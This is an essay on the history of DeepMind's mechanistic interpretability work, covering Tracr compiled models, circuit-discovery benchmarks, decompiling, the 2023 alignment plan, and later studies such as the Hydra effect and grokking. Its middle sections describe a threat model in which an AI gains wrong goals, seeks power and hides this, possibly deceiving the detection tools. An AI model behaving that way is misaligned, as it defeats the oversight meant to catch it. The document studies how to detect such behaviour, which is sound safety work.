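For inputs made of the letters a, b, c and x, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Some of them record which token is present and others record its position. One always contains 1, and one each is reserved for *is_x* and *frac_prevs*. With the input "xacx", the layers do the following:

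| Layer | What it does | Values at x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Writes the tokens and positions | |
| Attention 1 | Nothing | |
| MLP 1 | Writes *is_x* | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | Writes *frac_prevs* | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | Nothing | |

If an interpretability method assigned an important role to the first attention layer, anyone could prove it wrong by reading the program.

The sorting program is a little more complicated. In a list without repeats, a number's place is the count of smaller numbers. Two numbers in [30, 10, 20] are smaller than 30, so 30 belongs in position 2, counting from 0. An attention head can find the smaller numbers, but it averages and cannot count. The compiler therefore makes the head attend to the special token as well, and read a 1 from that token and a 0 from all the others. If the head selects *w* numbers, the average is

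*x* = 1/(1 + *w*),

which is 1/3 for the number 30. The next MLP recovers the count as *w* = 1/*x* − 1 = 2, and a later attention head moves each number to its place. A longer version of the program handles repeated values by first adding a small amount to each one according to its position, which breaks ties.

### Compressing a compiled model

Giving every variable its own dimensions makes a compiled model easy to read but unlike a trained one. Trained networks seem to use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature while another is active gives an error of cos 120°, or −0.5, but this does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

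Lindner and colleagues tried to produce superposition in a network they already understood. They reduced the residual stream from *D* dimensions to a smaller number *d*, using a single table of numbers *W* with *D* rows and *d* columns. At every layer, *W* translates the compressed stream into the form the layer expects and translates the layer's output back. The layers themselves stay fixed, and training adjusts only *W*, to minimize

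*L* = *L*_out + Σ |*h*ᵢ(*x*) − *ĥ*ᵢ(*x*)|².

The first term measures how far the compressed model's final output is from the original's. In the second, *h*ᵢ and *ĥ*ᵢ are the outputs of layer *i* in the original and compressed models, and the sum runs over all layers. This term is meant to make the compressed model follow the same steps as the original, not just reach the same answer.

The program that counts "x" tokens worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and worse with fewer. Each row of the compression matrix *W* shows how one of the original variables is represented in the smaller space. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the task, such as *is_x* and *frac_prevs*, mostly kept dimensions of their own. The markers for a, b and c disappeared, since the count depends only on whether a token is "x". The position markers overlapped, which agrees with Anthropic's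 earlier results on superposition in toy models, because a token has only one position and two position markers are never active together.

In a result that went beyond that earlier work, the variable *is_x* and the input marker for the letter x also overlapped, although they were often active together. They carry nearly the same information, so confusing them causes little error. Researchers could recognize this only because they knew what every variable meant.

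#### A different computation with the same answers

In the version of the paper presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later in 2023, Lindner and colleagues reported that the compressed model of the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layers did not produce the same outputs as the original's. They compared the outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and the average stayed around 0.8.

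The discrepancy came from the variable for a number's target position. The original model gives each possible position its own dimension, so with five positions it would record position 2 as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed model seems to have used one dimension and stored the position as a quantity. Both encodings allow correct sorting.

After compression, the program was no longer an exact description of the model. This was a setback because the purpose of compiling a model is to know how it works. It happened even though the layers were frozen and the loss penalized departures from the original steps. It also illustrates a problem that matters for safety, because the two models gave nearly the same answers and the difference was visible only in their internals. The Tracr paper described this as an opportunity to study which encodings networks prefer without first reverse-engineering a whole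 network.

### The limits its authors gave

RASP describes tasks with a definite answer at each position. A language model instead outputs a probability for every possible next token, and many of its parts make some tokens slightly more or less likely, which RASP cannot express. RASP's attention patterns are also yes-or-no, whereas a real head can attend to one token slightly more than another.

Even some yes-or-no patterns are hard to build. Suppose an attention head should select tokens that meet condition A or condition B. If the compiler adds the two scores, a token that meets both gets 2 and a token that meets one gets 1. Multiplying the scores by 100 then gives the first token practically all the attention, although both should count equally. Kramár proved that, outside some special cases, no other choice of weights solves this when the two conditions depend on separate variables. A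 programmer can avoid this problem by combining the variables first, but that takes many more dimensions.

Compiled models are also inefficient, since they reserve space for a variable in every layer, even those that never use it. They are unrealistic too, which could make an interpretability method look better than it is. People wrote the components by hand, and each variable lines up with particular dimensions, so a method might succeed just by reading those dimensions one at a time. Rotating the residual stream would remove that shortcut. Tracr's developers still thought that compiled models would always be simpler than trained ones and that nobody was likely to compile a full language model. They recommended treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A good method might also fail the test if it relied on something that only trained networks have.

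### An answer key that needed interpreting

An early outside test came within months, when Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) presented ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at a network's output and works backwards through the connections between components. At each connection, it replaces the information passing through with what the network would have sent for a different input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

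The researchers tried ACDC on circuits that people had found by hand in language models and on two Tracr models, the one that counts "x" tokens and one that reverses a list. They took the Tracr models' correct circuits to have 10 and 15 connections. ACDC did poorly on both, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when the researchers switched to replacing the information in each connection with zeros.

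Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explained why by reading the program. In the "x" model, one connection runs from the input straight to the attention head, which uses it only for the tokens' positions. The third token is in third place whatever the input, so replacing this information with its counterpart from another input changes nothing, and ACDC removes the connection as useless. Replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, so the connection then counts as essential. Conmy and colleagues had similarly noticed that parts that depended only on position dropped out of their results unless they scrambled the positions too.

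Miller and colleagues then redrew the correct circuits to fit the kind of replacement the algorithms used. They also adjusted two rival algorithms to test connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. They had scored poorly before because the original version of the correct circuits assumed a different test.

A program therefore determines what a network computes, but a researcher still has to decide whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task, and so which connections belong to the circuit. The same ambiguity affects circuits in language models, where it is much harder to notice. One of the circuits that Miller and colleagues examined, a well-known one in GPT-2, picks out a person's name in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its measured accuracy depended heavily on details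 of the test, and nobody had a program to show which test was the right one.

### More realistic test cases

Critics objected most to Tracr models' lack of realism. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warned that features and algorithms found in them may not generalize to naturally trained models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wrote that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero, none of its features are in superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. They argued that the compression in the original Tracr paper did not solve this because components that were entirely zero stayed that way.

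They therefore used the compiled models to train new, ordinary-looking transformers. They first matched each component of a Tracr model to a component of the new model. They then ran both models on one input while replacing a matched component's activations with those from a second input, and trained the new model to give the same output as the Tracr model. In the "x" program, for example, the first input could be "xacx" and the second "aaxx". If the component that computes *is_x* receives its values from the second input, they change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output should change to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. A model that passes many such tests reaches the right answers through the intended steps.

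That training still let components outside the intended circuit contribute to the output. So Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those components and penalized any effect on the output. The weights of the resulting models looked much more like those of naturally trained networks. The benchmark now has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Of these programs, 59 come from TracrBench, a collection of 121 programs that GPT-4 wrote.

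On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, an older method. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. A newer gradient-based method that needs less compute did about as well as ACDC.

These rankings may understate some methods that depend on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Gradients were unusually small in the benchmark's models, possibly because the researchers had trained the models until they passed every swap test. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros, components outside the intended circuits also affected the output. They attributed this partly to the test, which many researchers consider unreliable, but acknowledged that the circuits might not be entirely correct. Each model performs only one small task, so they did not use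 the benchmark to evaluate sparse autoencoders, a popular method for separating features that are in superposition.

By 2025, testing interpretability methods on models whose workings were already known was an established but minor part of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists compiled programs as one way to create such models. For *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built a larger benchmark, mainly around four ordinary language models, such as Llama and GPT-2, and added one model trained to contain a known circuit. In that model they could count how many of a proposed circuit's connections were right, while in the others they could measure only how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour.

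*Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes an attempt to combine the advantages of both by training a RASP algorithm into an existing language model. It worked only in part, because the planted algorithms did not consistently generalize to unfamiliar kinds of input. Other researchers kept to small models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still compiles programs with Tracr, then converts them into transformers with more realistic weights.

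### Turning weights back into programs

Tracr can also produce training data for decompiling, the task of recovering a program from a transformer's weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled about 533,000 randomly generated RASP programs and trained a transformer to write each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new examples, it reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals.

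Part of the gap between the two figures is harmless. In one case the decompiler produced "the absolute value of *x*" where the original had "*x* if positive, otherwise 0". Since *x* was a count and could not be negative, the two expressions are equivalent. But in general, a program that matches the outputs may describe a different computation from the one in the weights.

Thurnherr and Riesen suggested training a decompiler to detect only certain safety-related features, such as backdoors or deceptive tendencies. They also explained why their own decompiler was far from practical. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, unlike the dense, unstructured weights of trained networks. The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile. Even when it succeeded, a person might need several minutes to understand 5 to 12 lines of RASP.

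Two years later, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted programs from small transformers that had learned their tasks by ordinary training (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026). They rewrote each network as a program in a variant of RASP instead of training a decompiler. The program had a separate variable for every path through the residual stream. It was an exact translation except for a simplification of one standard component, but it was enormous. They then deleted every part whose removal made little difference and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple rules where they could. They counted the result as a success if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

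The first translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. The final program had three lines, which count the characters and output the one with the highest count. The method also found that a network that copied strings used an induction head, although no one had specified what to look for.

Their sorting network shows how a learned algorithm can differ from one that a person writes. The Tracr program counts how many values are smaller than each number. The trained network finds the smallest number that is larger than the current one and outputs it next. The algorithms differ partly because the trained network has a different task, which is to write its answer one number at a time. Still, a researcher who expected to find the Tracr algorithm in the trained network would have been looking for one it doesn't use.

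The method worked only on networks that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle the longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets). Huang and colleagues suspect that networks that fail on longer inputs rely on tangled shortcuts for which no short program exists. They doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, but it may contain short programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads in real language models suggest.

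## How far had the work become one safety agenda by early 2023?

Two months after releasing Tracr, DeepMind's Alignment Team published a plan to use mechanistic interpretability to detect deception and other misaligned reasoning during training. By then the work had a named leader, a clear safety purpose and some published results. But this was one team's agenda, and most of DeepMind's earlier research on what networks learn was not part of it.

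Krakovna presented the plan in a talk at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and posted the slides with Shah on 7 March 2023. The talk gave the alignment team's views, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed, and Krakovna described it as unfinished. Some readers still thought it covered all of the team's thinking on the subject, so Krakovna changed the title to make it sound less like a complete strategy.

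### The threat model

The team expected AGI to come from larger versions of existing models, trained on broad data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It thought only a few more fundamental innovations might be necessary. Such a system would plausibly pursue goals coherently in new situations, and would at some point understand that it was running on a computer and being trained by people.

The team was unsure how likely a catastrophe was. If one did happen, it thought the most likely course was this:

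1. The system acquires the wrong aim through specification gaming or, slightly more likely, goal misgeneralization.
2. During fine-tuning, the system starts to plan towards its goal and to seek power.
3. It hides this, and nobody finds out, partly because interpretability is hard.
4. The people in charge do not understand the warning signs in time.

The second step happens during fine-tuning because human feedback tends to make models more goal-directed, and because planning helps with the tasks developers fine-tune them for. In principle, researchers could look for the change by comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning.

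The third step is awkward for the plan because the difficulty of interpretability helps cause the catastrophe, and interpretability is also one of the main ways to prevent it. The team thought interpretability was possible but probably very hard. It expected powerful systems to be somewhat harder to understand, but not so much harder that the work was hopeless.

### Components and enablers

Krakovna asked the audience to imagine a map of all possible models. Red areas contain very capable, misaligned models that cause catastrophic harm, and blue areas contain equally capable, aligned models. Training follows a path across the map and by default ends in a red area. The team wanted to find a key point on the path, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and redirect training towards a blue area from there.

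The plan divided the necessary research into components, which help to build an aligned model, and enablers, which help to detect a dangerous one:

| Type | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Reward the right behaviour | Debate, process-based feedback, and the human feedback behind DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow |
| Component | Make the model learn the intended goal | Reducing goal misgeneralization, red teaming |
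| Enabler | Detect misaligned reasoning | Mechanistic interpretability, cross-examination |
| Enabler | Detect jumps in capability | Tests for dangerous capabilities, predicting sudden changes such as grokking |
| Enabler | Detect goal-directedness | |

In this scheme, interpretability helps find safety problems but does not by itself make a model safe. If a model's activations showed that it gave helpful answers during training only to avoid correction, developers would still need better feedback or a new training run to fix it. Cross-examination has the same purpose but needs no access to the model's internals, since it consists of questioning the model and checking whether its answers are consistent.

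Krakovna had already used the headings "components" and "enablers" in a June 2022 overview of alignment research. The enablers then were mechanistic interpretability, the study of bad incentives, and theoretical work on subjects such as agency. By March 2023 they all concerned detection. Grokking, which the team had advertised in 2022 as something to explain, had become a possible way to predict when a model's abilities would suddenly change. These changes suggest that the team was fitting separate projects into one plan, although some of the difference may be because the 2022 overview covered the whole field and not just DeepMind.

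On the Alignment Team, Vladimir Mikulik led the mechanistic interpretability project, Mary Phuong led tests for dangerous capabilities, Shah led work on goal misgeneralization, and Tom Everitt led a causal approach to alignment. The team's other project was Krakovna's outreach to colleagues within the company. Geoffrey Irving's Scalable Alignment Team worked mostly on components.

At the end of the talk, Krakovna called three of the small group's research areas "particularly big bets": scalable oversight (ways of helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves), mechanistic interpretability and capability evaluations.

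DeepMind and OpenAI both planned to use human feedback and to help people supervise stronger models. But DeepMind's team was less confident that these methods would work by default, so it relied more on detecting failures, which helps explain why it pursued interpretability. OpenAI also planned to use language models to do much of its alignment research, whereas DeepMind's alignment researchers mostly expected other people to build such tools.

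DeepMind's 2018 safety scheme had also treated interpretability as a check on other methods, but mainly as a way to monitor a system in operation. The 2023 plan would use interpretability earlier, when developers could still change the model or start again.

### Objections to the team's hopes

The plan rested on several hopes. One was that the worst outcomes happen when an AI system "knows" it is doing something people do not want. Another was that the techniques only have to keep training from producing a misaligned superintelligence, and do not have to work on one that already exists.

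A reader objected that these were a lot of hopes and asked whether the plan really treated them as assumptions. A team member, speaking personally, answered that most were plainly true statements that gave reasons for optimism. The two then went through the list.

They disagreed most about the second hope. The reader did not see why success with moderately capable systems would keep anyone safe from more capable ones, and wondered whether the team was counting on some decisive act in between. The team member was not, and argued instead that developers who catch early examples of deception are less likely to end up with a misaligned superintelligence at all. The technique is meant for that earlier stage, so it is no objection that a superintelligence would defeat it. This answers that objection well, but leaves open how much early detection improves the odds later. The team member thought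 it helped substantially and expected the reader to disagree strongly.

Krakovna made a similar point about timing in a comment on another researcher's threat model, which divided the development of dangerous AI into phases. The researcher had listed mechanistic interpretability under the last phase. Krakovna thought it would make the most difference earlier, when a model was first starting to understand its situation and become deceptive, because a model that was already deceptive in the last phase would get around interpretability tools.

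Early detection requires fast tools. Neel Nanda, who was about to join DeepMind, described a range of possible successes on the podcast AXRP (2023). At the low end, a large group could spend two years searching one system for signs of misalignment, which Nanda thought would be reasonably useful. Getting a fair idea within a day of whether a system was deceptive would be more useful. Automated checks that other alignment researchers could use to test their methods, or measurements that developers could build into training itself, would be better still. The team's plan required something near the top of this range, because a two-year audit would finish long after it was too late to redirect a training run.

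Another hope was that developers have an advantage over the model during training because they can start again, choose all the data it sees, and use interpretability to examine and change its beliefs and goals. The first two abilities already exist, but the third depends on the success of the research it is meant to support.

One reader also pointed out that a misaligned model needs to win only once. Suppose developers produce ten deceptive models over several years, and a test has a 90% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching all ten is

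0.9¹⁰ = 0.35,

so at least one probably gets through. Someone replied that people might also need to win only once, by building an aligned system that ends the period of danger. If that happened after two deceptive models instead of ten, the probability of catching them all would be 0.9², or 81%. A further comment doubted that either outcome would depend on one system. Many systems might together be able to take control even though none could do so alone, in which case it is hard to count wins on either side.

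In a brief exchange about interpretability itself, the reader agreed with the team that it was hard but not impossible. The team member explained that this claim was mainly an answer to people who say alignment cannot be done even in principle, and conceded that interpretability might be far beyond what anyone could achieve in the time available. That concession matters more than the agreement, because the tools could be possible to build and still arrive decades too late for the plan.

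The last hope was that researchers could train models against their detection methods, see whether the models learned to deceive them, and, if so, show the results to decision-makers. The reader worried that a model might deceive the tools without anyone noticing. Tests with planted faults, like the auditing game, only partly address this, because a model that became deceptive on its own might hide it differently.

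### Four marks of an agenda

By March 2023, the Alignment Team's interpretability work clearly had a stated reason and someone in charge, and it partly had published results and shared methods. These are better signs of a single agenda than a shared label, which scattered projects can have too.

The team gave a safety reason for its work before it presented a plan. It had required a theory of change for every project since at least May 2022 and published its argument from deception that October. The March talk made that argument part of a plan but added little to it.

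The talk publicly named Mikulik as leader, though he may already have had the role for some time. His authority covered one project, and nobody had a comparable role for interpretability across DeepMind.

The first major published result was Tracr, in January 2023. It did not explain any part of a trained language model, although doing so was the project's stated aim in the 2022 job advertisement.

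Some interpretability researchers had safety reasons to hold results back, so a lack of papers does not always mean a lack of progress. Nanda told AXRP that the most likely way his work could do net harm was by helping others build more powerful AI. He gave the example of S4, a new network design meant to keep track of information over long stretches of text. Its developers had compared it with induction heads, and Nanda suspected that the research on induction heads might have inspired it. He was very concerned about publishing anything that could directly improve the largest models, but more relaxed about publishing explanations of specific circuits in smaller ones.

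The work was least unified in its methods. The language model project followed Anthropic in trying to work out a model's algorithms from its weights and activations. Earlier studies at DeepMind had used probes, changes to an agent's environment and comparisons with an ideal agent. Some of the people behind those studies now worked together, but the team had not combined these methods into a standard procedure for examining a model.

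The agenda was also the team's rather than the company's. Since the safety researchers could not stop projects, Krakovna was trying to build relationships with decision-makers so that their advice would count. In an online discussion about Ought, an outside research organisation, Krakovna gave a rough idea of how hard this might be. If Ought had a 50% chance of influencing the alignment team at a large AI company, and that team had a 20% chance of influencing the company, Ought's chance of influencing the company would be

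0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.

The numbers were only an example, but Krakovna did think that persuading the company was the harder step.

### Why the work came together

No public record describes the decision to start the language model project. The documents are clearer about its methods, which followed Anthropic's, and its purpose, which the March talk connects directly to deceptive alignment. But the team may have formulated that purpose after the decision. Its main posts on its threat model appeared in November 2022, six months after the job advertisement listed the project, so the posts themselves cannot have prompted it.

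The worry behind them came earlier, as did McGrath and Mikulik's safety research on the internal workings of neural networks. DeepMind therefore had a motive and people with relevant experience before the team publicly listed mechanistic interpretability among its priorities, and neither alone can explain the timing.

Two things had changed by May 2022. First, Anthropic had published its research on transformers. Its study of induction heads was especially relevant to a team worried about future systems. Nanda told AXRP that the researchers had first found the mechanism in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion). He called this result the main evidence that findings from small models might hold in large ones, but admitted he was confused about how far they would.

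Large language models had also become the systems to study. If AGI was likely to come from scaled-up versions of them, as the team believed, explaining a language model was more useful for safety than explaining a chess program. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to have started the project. It made many more people pay attention to language models and may have helped the project later. In 2023 Shah noticed that some colleagues who had thought little about AGI were becoming more receptive to arguments about risk.

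The most plausible explanation is that Anthropic's results persuaded people who already wanted to detect deception that they now had a way to start. The timing and the wording of the advertisement both fit. But if the team's unpublished work began earlier, Anthropic's results redirected that work rather than starting it. McGrath also gives Chris Olah much of the credit for the field's progress, and in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution he praised Olah's persistence with the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. That is a judgement about the whole field, not about DeepMind's decision.

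### Who started the team?

Three people have a place in accounts of the team's beginnings: McGrath, Mikulik and Nanda.

The strongest claim for McGrath comes from Goodfire, the interpretability company he co-founded after leaving DeepMind. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, wrote that McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Menlo Ventures, an investor, called him a co-founder of the team in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Goodfire's own description of its staff is vaguer, mentioning only "founding members of interpretability efforts" at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

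A company and its investors have reason to emphasise a founder's experience. McGrath's own accounts are more modest. In MATS's *Thomas McGrath*, a short first-person profile, he lists his work at DeepMind, including interpretability of AlphaZero and language models, but does not claim to have founded a team.

An old copy of a Wikipedia article on PrivacyTools wrongly credits Nanda instead, with a starting date of February 2023. The mistake is understandable, because Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic and then independently, and he did join DeepMind at about that time. But in an AXRP interview released on 4 February, the host, Daniel Filan, introduced him as about to join an existing language model interpretability team. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had expected to be an individual researcher but ended up running the team "by accident" when its leader stepped down a few months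 after he joined.

These accounts are compatible if founding the team and leading it are treated as separate roles. McGrath was doing interpretability research in the safety group well before 2022 and was probably one of the people who started the team, perhaps the main one. Mikulik was leading the project in March 2023. Nanda took over later, almost certainly from Mikulik, although Nanda did not name his predecessor. It is less clear when a few people with a shared interest became a team, which may be why the founding claims differ.

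### The merger and the other interpretability team

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The alignment team had published its plan a month earlier, so the merger did not create the agenda. The merger brought more interpretability researchers into the same company, including Been Kim, a co-author of the AlphaZero study.

Kim's work remained separate. In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Kim ran one of DeepMind's other interpretability teams, whose style was very different from most mechanistic interpretability. He was discussing a study in which Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters. He considered it one of the field's most inspiring successes and the only case he knew of in which researchers had extracted superhuman knowledge from a network, but he warned that it had taken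 a great deal of effort and that chess was easier than many other subjects.

The best-known line of interpretability research from 2021 continued outside the alignment team's plan to detect deception, although McGrath belonged to both efforts. Much other work on how networks learn was also separate from that plan. Researchers working on in-context learning, protein structures and mathematics had their own questions, and neither the March plan nor the merger gave them a reason to organise their work around catastrophic risk.

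The alignment researchers kept their separate purpose in the larger company. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, 2024) described their group as the main one there working on technical approaches to existential risk. Nanda's arrival affected interpretability more directly than the merger did, because he soon became responsible for choosing the team's projects. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he still leads the team, though since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about the ambitious form of interpretability it was betting on in 2023.

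## Did the later results bear out the safety case?

The alignment researchers hoped that looking inside a model would reveal misaligned reasoning that its behaviour concealed. Later results gave more support to their concern that behaviour can mislead than to this hope. Behavioural tests misled researchers in at least one real case, but attempts to reverse-engineer whole models progressed slowly. In December 2025 DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up that goal in favour of simpler methods and narrower problems.

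### How Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions

Four months after the team presented its plan, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) applied the existing methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. A well-known earlier study had used a version of GPT-2 about 600 times smaller. Mikulik had proposed the project, and the paper's introduction gives detecting deceptive alignment as one reason for it.

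The researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions, which requires working out the right answer and then finding its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer, but only 26%, barely better than guessing, when it had to give the letter. The full model scored 65% by text and 68% by letter. Matching an answer to its letter was therefore a simple skill that only the large model had, and the researchers studied only this skill, on six subjects that Chinchilla knew well.

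Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, or 5,200 components in all. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each component directly added to the score of each letter. They subtracted the average over the four letters from each of these amounts. If a head adds 2.0 to the score for B and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 to the others, the average is 0.8, so its net effect on B is 1.2. 45 components, made up of 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the right letter.

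To check this, the researchers ran the model on one question while replacing the activations of those 45 components with activations from another question. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question, so the components did carry the choice of letter.

The most interesting heads are the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer at the end of the prompt and raise its probability. They rely on other heads that have collected information from the text of that answer. Some of the remaining heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.

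The researchers also examined what information the correct letter heads use to choose. Three dimensions were enough to tell the letters apart, with A, B, C and D near the corners of a tetrahedron. Restricting the heads' attention to those dimensions did not hurt performance. The natural guess was that the dimensions encode a general idea such as "the second item in a list".

If the three dimensions encoded only an answer's position in the list, the labels themselves should not matter. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance they were supposed to explain. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and these heads contributed almost nothing. The heads seem to combine general information about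 position in a list with something specific to the usual letters. The researchers summarized a head in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that the names of its variables were only roughly right.

The study answered one doubt from 2022 by showing that the methods could run on a very large model and find components that mattered. But it explained only the last steps of one simple skill, and not how Chinchilla determines the right answer. The work took a lot of labour, and the researchers called the results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". The explanation fitted ordinary exam questions but became unreliable when the questions used random letters. This failure is the most worrying part for safety, because someone checking for deception needs to know what a model will do in untested situations.

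### Layers that compensate for each other

The same month, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described a problem with one of the field's basic methods, removing part of a network to see what changes. The paper tested the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

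The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is the change in that score when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers recompute theirs. The total effect ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information they may use.

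For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the score of the model's preferred answer by less than that layer had directly contributed to it. In one example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers normally lower the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. In the middle of the network, where these changes were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

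Suppose one layer adds 10 points to the score of "baseball" and another adds 4. If later layers restore 7 of the 10 points when the first is removed, but none of the 4 when the second is removed, the score falls by 3 points in the first case and 4 in the second. A researcher who ranks layers by how much the score falls when each is removed will wrongly rank the second layer above the first.

Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, which makes it more robust to damage, but this model was trained without them. McGrath and colleagues could only guess at the cause. They had come across the effect while trying to automate such experiments with an algorithm similar to ACDC, the circuit-finding method that other researchers had tested on Tracr models.

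*The Hydra Effect* makes no safety argument, but its result affects any attempt to find deceptive reasoning by removing parts of a model. If researchers remove a suspicious component and the model behaves as before, that component may still have been responsible for the behavior, because other parts can compensate for its loss. The compensation was only partial, so removal experiments still provide some information. The study covered only whole layers and factual recall, and compensation might be stronger or weaker for more complicated reasoning.

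### Predicting when a network will generalize

The alignment team's grokking project was the clearest scientific success of the three. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* why a network that has already memorized its training examples later learns a general rule. They worked mainly with small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

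Their explanation depends on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Training minimizes

*L* = prediction error + (*α*/2)|*θ*|²,

where *θ* is the list of all the weights and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network contains one circuit that memorizes and another that computes the general rule. Both give correct answers on the training data, and training pushes the network to become more confident in them. The penalty favours whichever circuit can do this with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorize first and switch later.

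Memorizing takes more effort with every example, but a general rule does not. If the general circuit costs 30 units of weight, say, and memorizing costs 0.03 units per example, then memorizing is cheaper with 500 examples (15 units) and more expensive with 2,000 (60 units). The two are equal at 1,000. The theory says that every task of this kind has such a critical size, which led to four predictions:

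| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More data makes memorizing less efficient but does not affect the general rule | Train some networks on random labels, which they can only memorize, and others on enough data to learn the rule | Confirmed |
| A network that has learned the rule will return to memorizing if its dataset shrinks below the critical size | Continue training on a small part of the data | Accuracy on new examples fell sharply to near zero |
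| The strength of weight decay does not affect how much the network forgets | Repeat with different strengths | The results almost perfectly overlapped |
| Near the critical size, a network may settle on a mixture of both circuits | Train 200 networks just above the estimated size | At least 6 clearly did |

The second and third results are impressive because nobody had reported the effect before, and the theory predicted where it would occur. The fourth is weaker because the theory also allowed a network to settle on one circuit, and only a few runs showed the mixture. Grokking can also happen without weight decay, so the explanation is incomplete.

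The second result is somewhat relevant to safety, although the paper doesn't discuss this, because the network changes how it computes its answers while its answers on the training data stay perfect. But the theory offers little help in predicting sudden changes in large models, which the alignment team hoped to do. It predicts a sharp jump only if some circuits memorize quickly, others generalize slowly, and there are none in between. Varma and colleagues expected realistic models to contain many circuits that develop at different speeds.

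### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2024 the interpretability team spent much of its time on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one understandable concept, even when the model stores many concepts in superposition.

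Sparse autoencoders appealed to people worried about deception because nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. However, nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against. Researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of features, and it was unclear how much a slightly smaller error mattered.

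Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested them on a practical safety task and published the results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The training data included jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including kinds of jailbreaks and harmless requests that had not appeared in training.

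The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe. The results went the other way:

- An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A probe that used a single feature could not even fit the training data.
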